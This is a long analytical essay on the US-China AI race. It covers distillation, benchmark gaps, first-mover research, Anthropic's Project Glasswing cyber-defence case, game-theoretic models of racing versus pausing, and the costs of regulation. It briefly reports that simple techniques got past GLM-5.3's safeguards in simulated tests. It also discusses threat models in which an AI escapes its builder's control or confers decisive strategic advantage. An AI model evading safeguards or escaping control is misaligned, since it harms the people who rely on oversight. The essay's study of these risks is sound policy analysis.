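In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer still needs chips and a capable base model, but it avoids much of the trial and error. Researchers who change employers also bring knowledge of which experiments failed, and California, where many of the leading companies are, does not enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Theft is also possible, since a model's weights are a file that can be copied. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with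 stealing designs for the company's AI chips and data centres.

Some of these routes may be closing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Chinese companies relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models. The US government and the American companies moved against all three in November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. If the lag grows that much in 2027, the controls will have added more to America's lead than any domestic gain in speed.

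### Why months on a benchmark are not months of power

National power depends on how many copies of a model a country can run, and on what its firms, scientists and armed forces do with them. A benchmark score measures only how well the model answers one set of questions. If a Chinese company matched the best American model tomorrow, American companies could still run several times as many copies because they have several times as many chips.

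*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the United States, since data centres need a great deal of electricity. Benchmarks do not measure how quickly a country builds power plants or how many of its factories use AI.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* uses different tests for different periods, because a test that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 may now be too easy. If every serious model scores close to the maximum, the gap appears to have closed even when the leader is still ahead on harder tasks.

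### What research on first movers found

Management scholars have argued for decades about whether firms benefit from being first. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out three ways a pioneer can gain an advantage. It can learn from experience before its rivals have any, and patent what it learns or keep it secret. It can take scarce assets, such as the best sites or suppliers. It can also win customers who later find it costly to switch.

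They gave equal attention to the disadvantages. Followers copy the pioneer's work cheaply and wait until it is clear what customers want. A change in technology can also leave the pioneer with the wrong factories and habits.

In AI, control of scarce assets looks like the strongest argument for moving first. Chips and electricity are limited, and a company that reserves them denies them to others. The advantage a pioneer gains from experience is less secure when rivals can train on its models' outputs.

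In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories through publications from the time. Earlier studies had mostly asked surviving firms whether they had been first, which left out pioneers that had failed and let successful latecomers claim to have been first. Golder and Tellis found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed, and that the average pioneer's market share was 10 percent. The firms that led their markets early on had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8 percent of them failed. In disposable nappies, for example, Chux was on sale decades before Pampers.

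Golder and Tellis's findings are good evidence against assuming that the first company in a market keeps it, but weaker evidence about countries. Most of the categories were consumer goods, which do not require tens of billions of dollars in equipment. A country can also keep its lead after its pioneering company fails. If OpenAI failed and Anthropic took its customers, Golder and Tellis would count OpenAI as a failed pioneer, but the United States' position would not change.

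### Invention and diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues more broadly that the advantage from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, goes to the country that spreads them most widely. These technologies make countries rich by raising productivity, but only after many industries have reorganised around them, which takes decades. Spreading them depends on having large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians as well as a few brilliant laboratories. Ding thinks the usual account, that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while its monopoly lasts, misses this process.

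Ding examines three industrial revolutions. Britain rose in the first because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery for different trades. In the second, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the third, Japan took the lead in important parts of electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Japan never did, which Ding attributes to American businesses adopting computers more widely.

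RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that national security officials are preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, when they should be preparing for AI's slow spread through the economy. On this view, a three-month lead hardly matters by itself, and a government would do better to train technicians and help hospitals and small manufacturers use existing models.

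There are good objections to this argument. Three cases are a small sample, and the United States also had a large population and abundant resources when it overtook Britain. AI may spread much faster than electricity did because it reaches people through phones and computers they already own. If so, a lead of months might matter more than it used to. Invention and diffusion are also harder to separate with AI, because a country needs chips both to train a model and to serve a hundred million users. A single military capability can matter long before an economy has reorganised around it, as nuclear weapons did.

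Ding's theory explains which countries get rich over several decades, not which ones write the rules. Diffusion at home might help a country write the rules if it gives its engineers more experience to bring to standards bodies, but Ding did not choose his cases to test this.

### What a head start bought: Project Glasswing

The best evidence that a short lead can improve security comes from Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected defenders access so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber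 capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws.

Rivals caught up within five months:

- By 23 June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).
- On 26 June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that open-weight models had come so close that restricting Mythos no longer contained the danger.
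- On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, much as Anthropic had done, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.
- On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

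The last date needs some care because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and because Lee and Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Six to seven months before late August, when the weights were due, Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore be the weaker model overall, but that doesn't reassure much if it can build a working attack.

It is hard to say how much safer the 10,000 discoveries made anyone. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of these flaws without such a model. A discovery also helps only once someone repairs the flaw and users install the repair. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out an attack from a published repair before the update reached users, so a repair can briefly increase the danger. In October a wave of serious vulnerability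 disclosures became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes overstretched emergency teams but sees their effort as a sign that the system is working. Black October could have been worse without Glasswing, but nobody can measure by how much.

Both sides of the dispute can use this case. Abiri's claim that dangerous capabilities spread within months held up well, but he underestimates what defenders can do in those months. They could do it only because a company willing to share access with them developed the capability first. However, the benefit came from Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back. If it had raced to deploy the model to everyone, attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders. The gain was also only partly national, because a repair to widely used software protects users in China as well as in the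 United States.

### Could a short lead become decisive?

Supporters of speed reply that leads have been short because human researchers on both sides work at roughly the same pace. If AI took over the research, they argue, the leader might pull away.

Suppose American companies automate their research first, and it then runs ten times as fast. By the time a rival three months behind does the same, the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. The same three-month lag will then mean a gap in capability ten times as large. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of months could then decide military competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.

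Nobody knows whether research would speed up that much. Automated research can keep accelerating without more chips if AI software more than doubles in efficiency each time researchers double their total effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) thought this condition was likely to hold, though the data are poor.

The main counterargument is that experiments need computing power, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. Extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips in one version of their model but not in another. A chip bottleneck would slow the process, but it would also favour the country with 72 percent of the computing power.

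Recent public data are mixed on whether automated research is accelerating the leaders' progress. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index in the autumn of 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues note that it scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models. This is consistent with acceleration, though one strong model could have other causes. Mozilla's figures suggest otherwise, since the length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If automated research were already widening the lead, task length should be doubling faster for closed models.

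A leader would also need time to turn better models into power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it could not stop the Soviet Union from building one. A defender of speed could fairly answer that atomic bombs did not help anyone design better bombs, but a country whose AI designs a superior weapon in a week still needs factories to build it and soldiers who know how to use it.

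The leader would have the best chance of preserving such an advantage if it kept its strongest models secret. Rivals could not distil a model they could not query, although they could still try to steal it. But a secret model has no foreign customers and does not shape technical standards, so a country that hid its best AI to secure a decisive lead would give up much of the influence that first deployment was supposed to bring.

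## How competition changes decisions about safety

Safety testing takes time, and a developer with a three-month lead has little to spare. Critics of the speed-first view expect rivals to cut their testing short. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built small mathematical models of when this would happen. Most of the models concern artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, because the prize and the danger would be greatest there. Their conclusions vary widely, in large part because their assumptions differ about how much worse a disaster would be than losing the race.

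### Why a narrow gap can be dangerous

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Caution slows development, so the model subtracts safety from capability, and the competitor with the highest result wins. The winner deploys its AI, with a probability of success equal to its safety level, and everyone suffers if the deployment goes badly.

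Suppose two states know each other's capability. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. A safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. η is close to 0 between friends and 1 between the bitterest enemies, for whom a safe win by the rival is as bad as a disaster.

The laggard will cut its safety as long as it prefers a reckless win to letting the leader win, so it stops at 1 − η times the leader's safety. The leader can be safer than the laggard by the size of its lead and still win. Together, these conditions set the leader's safety at the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 lets the leader be perfectly safe, a lead of 0.45 means a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 means a 90 percent chance.

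A large lead gives the leader time to be cautious, which gives the speed-first view some support. But the leader has to use that time for caution, and rivals a few months apart have little of it.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same formula as the extreme case of a more general model, where the better performer always wins. The general model adds luck, and they call how reliably better performance wins "decisiveness". A state gains little by dropping its safeguards when decisiveness is low, so it mostly keeps them, but both states weaken their safeguards when decisiveness is high because a tiny advantage decides the race.

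They also model whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's progress. States that discover a wide gap feel less pressure to cut safety, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has little to fear. States that discover they are nearly level cut safety drastically. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, open information is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above 6, and less dangerous below that. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

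One historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they did not have, hoping that the United States would give up. American planners could not check the boast, believed they were behind, and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers picked this case and three others to illustrate four combinations of gap and secrecy, so it shows how the mechanism could work but does not test it.

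AI competition appears to meet some of the conditions that make a race dangerous, but not all of them. The published scores of American and Chinese models are close, and anyone can compare them. That combination is dangerous if the race is decisive, though private models make the true gap less certain. A lead of a few months has so far settled very little, which suggests that the race is not very decisive, at least for current models.

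Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, that a laggard catching up can make a race either more or less dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over many rounds, partly by luck, and in each round either can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A laggard gambles on a risky version if it regards the leader as a serious enemy and is close enough for the gamble to work. In that case, catching up reduces the danger. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too far behind, it holds back, and catching up increases the danger. They compare this to the end of a footrace, where runners who are level may win honestly and those far behind have given up, but someone a little way back can win only by taking a short cut.

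So a policy that widens the American lead, such as chip controls, could make China either more careful or less careful. The effect depends on how hostile the two governments are and whether China still thinks it could win, and the model provides no way to measure either.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

In Armstrong's model, a disaster has a value of 0, which is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. That seems wrong for a technology that might kill everyone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set no limit on how bad the disaster can be and ask when a purely self-interested state would pause.

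Each of two states either races or pauses. A pause here means slower development with perfect safety, so one of the two still reaches superintelligence first. Five quantities matter:

- Δ, the capability gap, is the leader's advantage. At parity it is 0.
- σ is uncertainty about whether and how capability turns into superintelligence. When σ is small, the more capable state nearly always wins.
- s is the safety level when racing, meaning the chance that a racing winner keeps control. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state has a safety level of 1.
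- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of lost control. Both states get −C, whoever caused it.

Let P be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. P is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) for the leader and one minus that for the laggard. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the two states are evenly matched, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

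Now take a state whose rival is pausing.

1. If it pauses too, there can be no disaster. It is sure of 1 − W, and it gains a further W if it wins. Its expected payoff is (1 − W) + P × W.
2. If it races, its chance of winning rises to a higher value, P_R. But each win now carries a risk of 1 − s, and a disaster costs it both the prize of 1 and the penalty C. Its expected payoff is (1 − W) + P_R × [W − (1 − s)(1 + C)].
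3. Pausing is at least as good when P × W ≥ P_R × [W − (1 − s)(1 + C)]. Dividing by P_R and rearranging gives (1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W × (1 − P/P_R). On the left is the expected damage from a reckless win. On the right is what racing adds to the state's prospects.
4. Because racing multiplies the odds by e^B, the term 1 − P/P_R equals (1 − P)(1 − e^(−B)). Substituting this and solving for C gives the joint-pause threshold:

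C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

If the rival is racing, the state faces a risk of 1 − s whoever wins, unless it pauses and wins anyway. Pausing cuts its chance of winning to a lower value, P_S. Each win then brings the usual advantage over losing to a racer, s × W, and also avoids the expected damage (1 − s)(1 + C). Pausing is at least as good when P_S × [s × W + (1 − s)(1 + C)] ≥ P × s × W. The same algebra gives the lone-pause threshold:

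C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Two intermediate lines in the paper's appendix contain small errors, but its final formulas agree with these. The thresholds for a 15 percent risk are as follows.

| Case | State | Pauses beside a pausing rival if C is at least | Pauses against a racing rival if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Either | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Parity, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Either | 0.81 | 5.91 |
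| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Either | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Leader | Below zero | 1.35 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Laggard | 3.56 | 16.38 |

A smaller prize for winning and more uncertainty about the technology both make pausing easier. A capability gap gives the two states different incentives to pause. Pausing lowers a state's capability by 0.15 units, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead can pause and still beat a racing laggard 62 percent of the time. If the laggard also pauses, the leader would pause even if C were zero. The laggard's chance of winning is only 12 percent if both pause but 38 percent if it alone races, so it takes a much worse prospect to make the laggard pause.

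Which choices are stable, in the sense that neither state would gain by changing its own, depends on where C falls. Roussel and colleagues find four situations. Three of them appear at parity, where the payoffs to one state (with W = 1 and σ = 0.1) are:

| Outcome | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
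| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, even though both would do better if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues call it "preemption", and at parity it occurs whenever C is below 1.59.

When C is 4, each state does best by doing whatever its rival does. A joint pause and a joint race are therefore both stable, and a state that expects its rival to race will race too. This situation is called "trust", and at parity it occurs when C is between 1.59 and 8.86.

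When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, if only just, and they call the result "safe harmony".

The remaining situation, "subversion", arises only when there is a gap between the leader and the laggard. With Δ = 0.2 and C between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Both race if C is below that range, and both pause if it is above, because the leader will then pause regardless and the laggard prefers to pause too. By these formulas, the trust situation disappears once Δ passes about 0.13, so no value of C produces it at this gap. A clear leader therefore does not need the laggard's promise to pause if C is high, but cannot get the laggard to pause if C is moderate.

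The thresholds look low. A government that believed in a 15 percent risk and thought losing control might end human life would surely put C above 9, and under the model it would then pause even against a racing rival. No government with a frontier industry has paused. Perhaps none of them has thought about the risk in these terms, but they may also think the risk is much smaller than 15 percent. The model handles that second possibility poorly because it uses s both for how dangerous racing is and for how much speed it adds, so a less risky race is automatically a slower one. If racing added the same speed at a 2 percent risk, the joint-pause threshold at parity would rise from 1.59 to about 18.

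Governments' beliefs about the danger therefore matter a great deal. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit, the new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order. But Trump's reversal of that order shows that perceptions in Washington can move the other way after an election.

### Competing companies

Companies that train frontier models compete with rivals at home and abroad. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three such companies. Each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the model, a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its odds.

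The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When companies race, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same research share for every company, chosen to maximise their joint value, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

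Only the figures for the common rule are results of the model. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and that computing power doubles every six months. He then adjusts the strength of the competition until the companies choose to race at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that companies are racing dangerously, because it starts from a scenario in which they are. It does give a rough idea of how far their incentives lead them away from what would be best for them as a group.

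The companies race because each one requires a much larger safety gain to accept a month's delay than the three would if they acted together. Acting together, they would wait another month if it reduced the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for getting their money later. A single racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The other 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize.

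An audit of safeguards does not change any of these terms, so Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which relies on internal controls and audits, would not slow the race. It could still make the race safer. If audits pushed every company to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. But the companies would also raise research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which would undo part of the gain. With the same share devoted to safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent.

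Restraint by one company alone would not help much either. If it slowed to the coordinated pace, its two rivals would ease off only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 percent.

The coordinated pace, however, is practically a halt, with only 0.06 percent of computing power going to capability research. A milder rule that delayed arrival by at most a year would leave the risk at 47 percent. If the chance of catastrophe started at 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule would lower it to about 4 percent, a much smaller reduction in absolute terms. If it started below about 12 percent, the calibration would break down, because no level of competition would make companies choose the assumed racing speed.

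Gan's strangest result is that all companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out. Publication would also inform foreign rivals, which Gan's model excludes, so a government worried about China could not use the result as it stands.

### What people did in an experimental race

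All these models assume that competitors calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a simple race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 338 in their main regressions.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

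At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people facing a 90 percent maximum would behave more safely than those facing a 60 percent maximum, and that people's taste for gambling would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Those in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64 percent of the time.

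That is a lot of risk-taking when the chance of losing one's winnings can reach 90 percent. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. A player who always chose Unsafe against a rival who always chose Safe would win about 122 units but keep them only one time in ten. But some Unsafe play made sense, because a single Unsafe choice carried little risk and was enough to beat a rival who made none.

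The finding in the paper's title came from a later search for other patterns. When both players had just chosen Safe, players chose Unsafe less often the further ahead they were, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players could only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival.

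The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. When the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it next roughly doubled. This analysis was also unplanned, and the researchers warn against reading the result as cause and effect. Still, it fits many earlier experiments in which people reciprocate both cooperation and defection.

The result may be relevant to AI, since a developer may drop a safeguard because a competitor just has. But the stakes were only a few pounds, and the players were individuals without boards, voters or lawyers. The risk also affected only a winner who had chosen to take it, whereas in most of the models above a disaster harms everyone.

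### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The practical dispute is about what a government should expect from its rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state will break an agreement whenever it can get away with it, even if it is sure the other side is complying. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather keep the agreement and breaks it only for fear that the other will. Reassurance and inspections can solve a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties or a change in what the winner gains. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the prisoner's dilemma reading to arguments like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in which a country that stops merely lets a worse one win.

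*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models two equal countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Their choice is a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downside of accelerating, both countries accelerate. If the downside is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation also becomes stable. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

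Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should conclude that states are in the trust dilemma. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these two assumptions.

- A nuclear-armed rival that saw the project coming would have reason to attack the data centres before it finished.
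- A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if it escaped control.
- Even under control, it would give whoever ran it enough power at home to overwhelm a democracy.

A rational state would therefore prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected others to.

This is a good reply to people who fully hold both assumptions, but the conclusion also requires the dangers to be large enough compared with the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state at parity with a decisive advantage at stake (W = 1) and a cost of lost control equal to the prize (C = 1) is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and leaves it only when C passes 1.59. Someone who thinks engineers will probably keep control of the system, and that China would not dare to attack, can accept Katzke and Futerman's premises and still want to race.

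Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes that a large enough danger would restrain states. In the paper's model, two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy first or let its rival do so. Deploying costs I. With probability π, the AI is safe, and the first state to deploy gains V while the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer a disaster of size D.

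- Going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Going second is worth −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A state prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. If π = 0.9 and I = 1, the state deploys whenever the prize exceeds about 1.1. But deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 6.7 if D is 50, or 57 if D is 500. Tan calls the range of prizes for which a state deploys despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and it widens as D increases.

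He adds that a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry, because it believes going first would lower the chance of disaster. This reason gets stronger as D increases, so the people most afraid of the technology may race hardest. He gives Anthropic's Dario Amodei as one example.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that waiting changes only who deploys. It compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. It also gives the careful state no chance of deploying first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses at parity while its rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, which lowers the total risk from 15 to about 12 percent. Because of that small reduction, the disaster term remains in their model, whereas it cancels out in Tan's.

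Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race and says that his own model describes a race already under way. His model would apply to a government that was certain its rival would deploy next week, with the same safeguards. Governments have rarely known this much about a rival, but they have often acted as if they did. American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one that was nowhere near completion.

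There is not yet enough evidence to call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one depends on how large the two governments believe C, W and s to be, and nobody has measured those beliefs. The trust interpretation has the same problem, but acting on it is less dangerous as long as a government checks what the other side is doing.

### What the models leave out about real states

The claim that self-interest always compels a country to race is false, because several consistent models of AI competition contain conditions under which it does not. These models also show which beliefs would change a government's choice. They cannot show which situation the United States and China are in, because their results depend on values the modeller chooses.

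They also assume that both countries are racing toward the same goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. There is some evidence against this view, since Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan is not a national programme, and the distinction matters a good deal in a trust dilemma. If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, they will race, and China will then have a reason to race too.

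Governments would also find it hard to correct such a mistake. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single decision-maker, but they concede that an American administration also competes to stay in office every four years, which may reward a quick success over a sensible long-term policy. Their model also has only two players and one round, which ends when one of them succeeds. In a real race, the loser could go on to build its own system and have its own accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled a version of this in which the loser's risky tests before the finish could also cause the disaster. Both states became less careful, because each state's caution then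 protected it from only part of the danger.

The choice between racing and pausing also leaves out policies that governments actually adopt, such as the 30-day review in Trump's order of June 2026. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option of more safety without stopping. They expect it to be rational only in a narrow range of conditions, but they have not worked this out. Armstrong's older model fits such a policy better because it lets safety vary by degrees. In its terms, a full month of review would use up about a third of a three-month lead, and the leader would stay ahead as long as it did not also lose time elsewhere.

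## What safety rules cost in speed and return in adoption

A 30-day review will often delay a leading developer by less than 30 days. The larger costs of regulation are harder to see because they include products never launched and investments never made. Rules for frontier models are too new for these costs to have been measured well, so the best evidence comes from privacy and labour law. Supporters of the governance-first view also expect safety rules to increase adoption, because people should be more willing to use AI they trust. Surveys and usage figures give that idea only weak support.

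### Four costs

A rule can slow a developer in four ways:

- A one-off delay: the developer has finished a model and waits while somebody checks it.
- A continuing expense: the developer pays people every year to run tests, keep records and write reports.
- Abandoned projects: a company withdraws a product, or never launches it, because complying would cost more than the product would earn.
- Uncertainty: a company or its investors cannot tell what the government will allow, so they hold back until they know.

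More staff and fixed deadlines can shorten regulatory delays. Abiri reports that the median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He also says that most leading Chinese models cleared registration within weeks once regulators standardised the paperwork, although Baidu had waited about six months.

Extra staff do not help a company that does not know what next month's rules will be. Kerry (2026) complains in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* of Washington's "haphazard lurches" in AI policy that summer. A developer could have budgeted for any one of the policies but would have struggled to budget for all of them.

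### What a review takes from a lead

The share of a lead that a review uses up is

(D − P − R) / L

where D is the length of the review, P is the part of it that overlaps with preparation the developer would be doing anyway, R is any delay that rivals face, and L is the lead, all in days. A 30-day review takes the full third of a three-month lead, or a ninth of a nine-month lead, only if P and R are both zero. The review must also actually hold up the release.

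The table also includes two milder cases. In one, the developer spends 20 days of the review on work it had to do before launch anyway, such as setting up servers. In the other, the rival waits two weeks, as Z.ai did before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

| Review | Case | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | No overlap, rival does not wait | 33% | 11% |
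| 30 days | 20 days overlap with other work | 11% | 4% |
| 30 days | Rival waits two weeks | 18% | 6% |
| 90 days | No overlap, rival does not wait | 100% | 33% |
| 90 days | 20 days overlap with other work | 78% | 26% |
| 90 days | Rival waits two weeks | 84% | 28% |

The 90-day review period first proposed in Washington could therefore have used up America's whole lead in general ability, which makes the companies' resistance easier to understand. But a review adds no delay if the developer was going to wait anyway. Anthropic chose to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from commercial release, and officials could have tested the model in those weeks.

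These losses do not add up from one model to the next. If reviews delay every model by 30 days but researchers keep working during them, the leader's fifth model comes out 30 days late, just as its first did. The delay grows only if the company needs sales or user data from one model to build the next.

### Evidence that rules slow innovation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and launches of new ones then fell by 47.2 percent. The number of apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as launches. Developers apparently could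 not predict which apps would succeed, so the fall in launches removed good apps along with bad ones.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the law was probably not the main cause. Google was removing outdated apps for the first time, and the Play Store lost more than 116,000 of them in a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, also subject to the law, lost only about a tenth of its apps afterwards, about as many as it had lost before. The original study had no comparison group of apps outside the law's reach. Janßen and colleagues admit that such apps are hard to find, because the GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU.

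Their survey of 650 German developers is harder to dismiss. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had built an app and decided not to launch it. The GDPR did end some projects, but neither the survey nor the app counts show how many.

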